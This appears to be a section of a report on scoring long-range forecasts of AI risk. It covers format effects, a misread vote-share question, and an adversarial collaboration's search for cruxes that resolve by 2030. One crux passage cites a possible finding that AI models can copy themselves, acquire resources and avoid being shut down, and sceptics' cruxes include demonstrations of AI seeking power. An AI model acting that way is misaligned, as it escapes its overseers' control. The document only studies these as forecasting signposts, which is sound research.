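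Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, and correcting an incoherent forecast can make it worse. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who starts too high but raises the estimate too little for longer periods, giving 50% over 5 years and 60% over both 10 and 25 years. Compounding the 50% coherently would give 75% over 10 years and 97% over 25. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster's lower estimates will score better than the coherent ones.

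A simple baseline can also be perfectly coherent. Laplace's rule gives consistent probabilities when applied to a single kind of event, and so does a forecast of one in a million every year. Passing a coherence test therefore can't show that a person's forecasts contain more information than a baseline, though failing one shows that at least some of the numbers don't represent a settled belief.

### Changes of wording and format

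Another test is to word the same question in two ways. If the answers differ greatly, they depend on the wording as well as on people's beliefs about the risk.

In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the risk of extinction in two formats. Estimates given as odds of "1 in X" were about a million times lower than estimates given as percentages. Commenters under the institute's announcement suggest that people associate percentages with ordinary events, such as elections, and odds with very unlikely ones, such as winning a lottery. Another commenter suspects that the low-probability examples given with the odds format mattered more than the format itself. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by testing both formats with the same examples.

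It is unclear how much the odds format affects the estimates of experts and superforecasters. An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter objected that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, their median estimates for extinction would be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, and the two groups would almost agree.

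Even a slight effect from the format would matter, because the gap between the two medians is only 0.9 orders of magnitude. If the format affected experts 15% as much as the public, and didn't affect superforecasters at all, it would shift the experts' median by the entire gap. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the XPT's figures could be too high or too low.

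Other formats may be more reliable. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares two ways of asking the same 36 questions. In one, people gave the probability that a quantity would fall in each of five ranges. In the other, they gave the values they thought it had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The second format measured differences between forecasters more consistently across questions. Because it lists no ranges, it also avoids the bias towards giving each range an equal share. The equivalent for extinction would be to ask for the year by which the risk reaches 1%, allowing "never" as an answer. Researchers could then check whether people's answers agree with the probabilities they give for fixed dates.

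### When a forecast of opinion is read as a forecast of the event

A question's wording can also change what the number means. One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which was a predicted share of votes, but the first version of the institute's report presented it as the probability of rapid progress.

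The two can be very different. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't.

| What the expert reports | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 20% |
| Share of votes, if the score is based on squared error | 26% |
| Share of votes, if the score is based on absolute error | 10% |

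The second answer is the probability-weighted average of the two possible shares, and the third is the more likely share. LEAP used squared error. With the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would correspond to a 16% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress won't be rapid could also answer 23% if they expect 23% of panelists to misjudge it.

The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake, but no correction can recover what the respondents meant. The question ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered as if it asked for a probability. Others may have done the same, so the average could mix probabilities with vote shares.

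The institute sensibly asked about votes because they can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The problem affected one of 18 questions, and the solution is to ask separately for the respondent's own probability and for a forecast of the panel's vote. The evaluator can then score the vote forecast and report the respondent's own probability as the expert's belief.

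### Signposts that resolve by 2030

The remaining substitute is to find nearer events that bear on the long-range risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, debated and looked for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. These questions would usually resolve by 2030. The institute calls this an adversarial collaboration because people who disagree design the test together.

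The risk was an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had received more attention since the release of GPT-4.

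To measure a crux, the institute asked for the probability of the event and for the person's estimate of the risk if it happened and if it didn't. In one illustration, a concerned person starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. These numbers are coherent because their weighted average is the original estimate:

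0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The same arithmetic limits how much a crux can narrow a disagreement. People can expect to change their minds, but not in a particular direction, or they should have done so already. If both sides give an event the same probability, and the concerned side would remain more worried whatever happened, the expected gap between them can't shrink. A useful crux therefore has to be an event whose probability they disagree about.

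One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview, Karger says that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% gives it a 40% chance, and would move to 31% if it happens and 21% if it doesn't. The gap between the two sides' estimates is 24.9 percentage points. The sceptic expects it to shrink to about 21.0 points, mostly because the concerned person will become less worried. The concerned person expects it to shrink only to about 24.5 points, because the sceptic will become more worried.

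An evaluator can score forecasts of such a signpost in the usual way. The baseline might be a trend in the relevant capability or a base rate for similar findings. The table uses an invented baseline of 10% and gives each side's information gain over it.

| Forecast | Gain if the signpost happens | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned person, 40% | +2.0 bits | −0.58 bits |
| Sceptic, 1% | −3.3 bits | +0.14 bits |

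If the signpost doesn't happen, the sceptic scores 0.72 bits better than the concerned person, which is about 180 times the evidence from humanity's survival to 2030. This is evidence about who forecast the signpost better, and it bears on the 2100 estimates only as far as the signpost does. In this example, the concerned person would still put the risk at 21%. The evaluator needs the baseline to see that most of the sceptic's lead came from the concerned person's error, since the sceptic scored only 0.14 bits better than a simple rule.

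The evaluator can also check whether people change their minds as they said they would. A good baseline is the no-change forecast, which predicts that everyone will keep their present estimate. That forecast would have been hard to beat in both the XPT and the adversarial collaboration.

The participants themselves didn't expect to converge. The institute estimated that the METR question would reduce the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. At least half of each group had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, but the two groups' best questions were mostly different. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither AI's near-term economic effects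 nor progress in many of its capabilities were strong cruxes, so most of the AI forecasts that evaluators can score soon would not have changed these participants' estimates much.

Several signposts together might shift forecasts more than a single one. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing signposts that are strongly related to the long-range outcome but only weakly related to one another, so that each adds new information. The adversarial collaboration didn't examine how its cruxes were related, so nobody knows how far several of them together would shift people's forecasts.

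The small expected movement doesn't prove that either side is unreasonable. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and a single question that could settle the matter would probably have narrowed their disagreement already. The groups seemed to understand each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But for both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Participants may expect their peers to respond to new evidence, but they may also be inclined to follow the people around them. If they do follow their peers, the 11 estimates in each group contain less information than 11 independent estimates would.

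Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Both dates will still be possible if no such change has happened by 2030.
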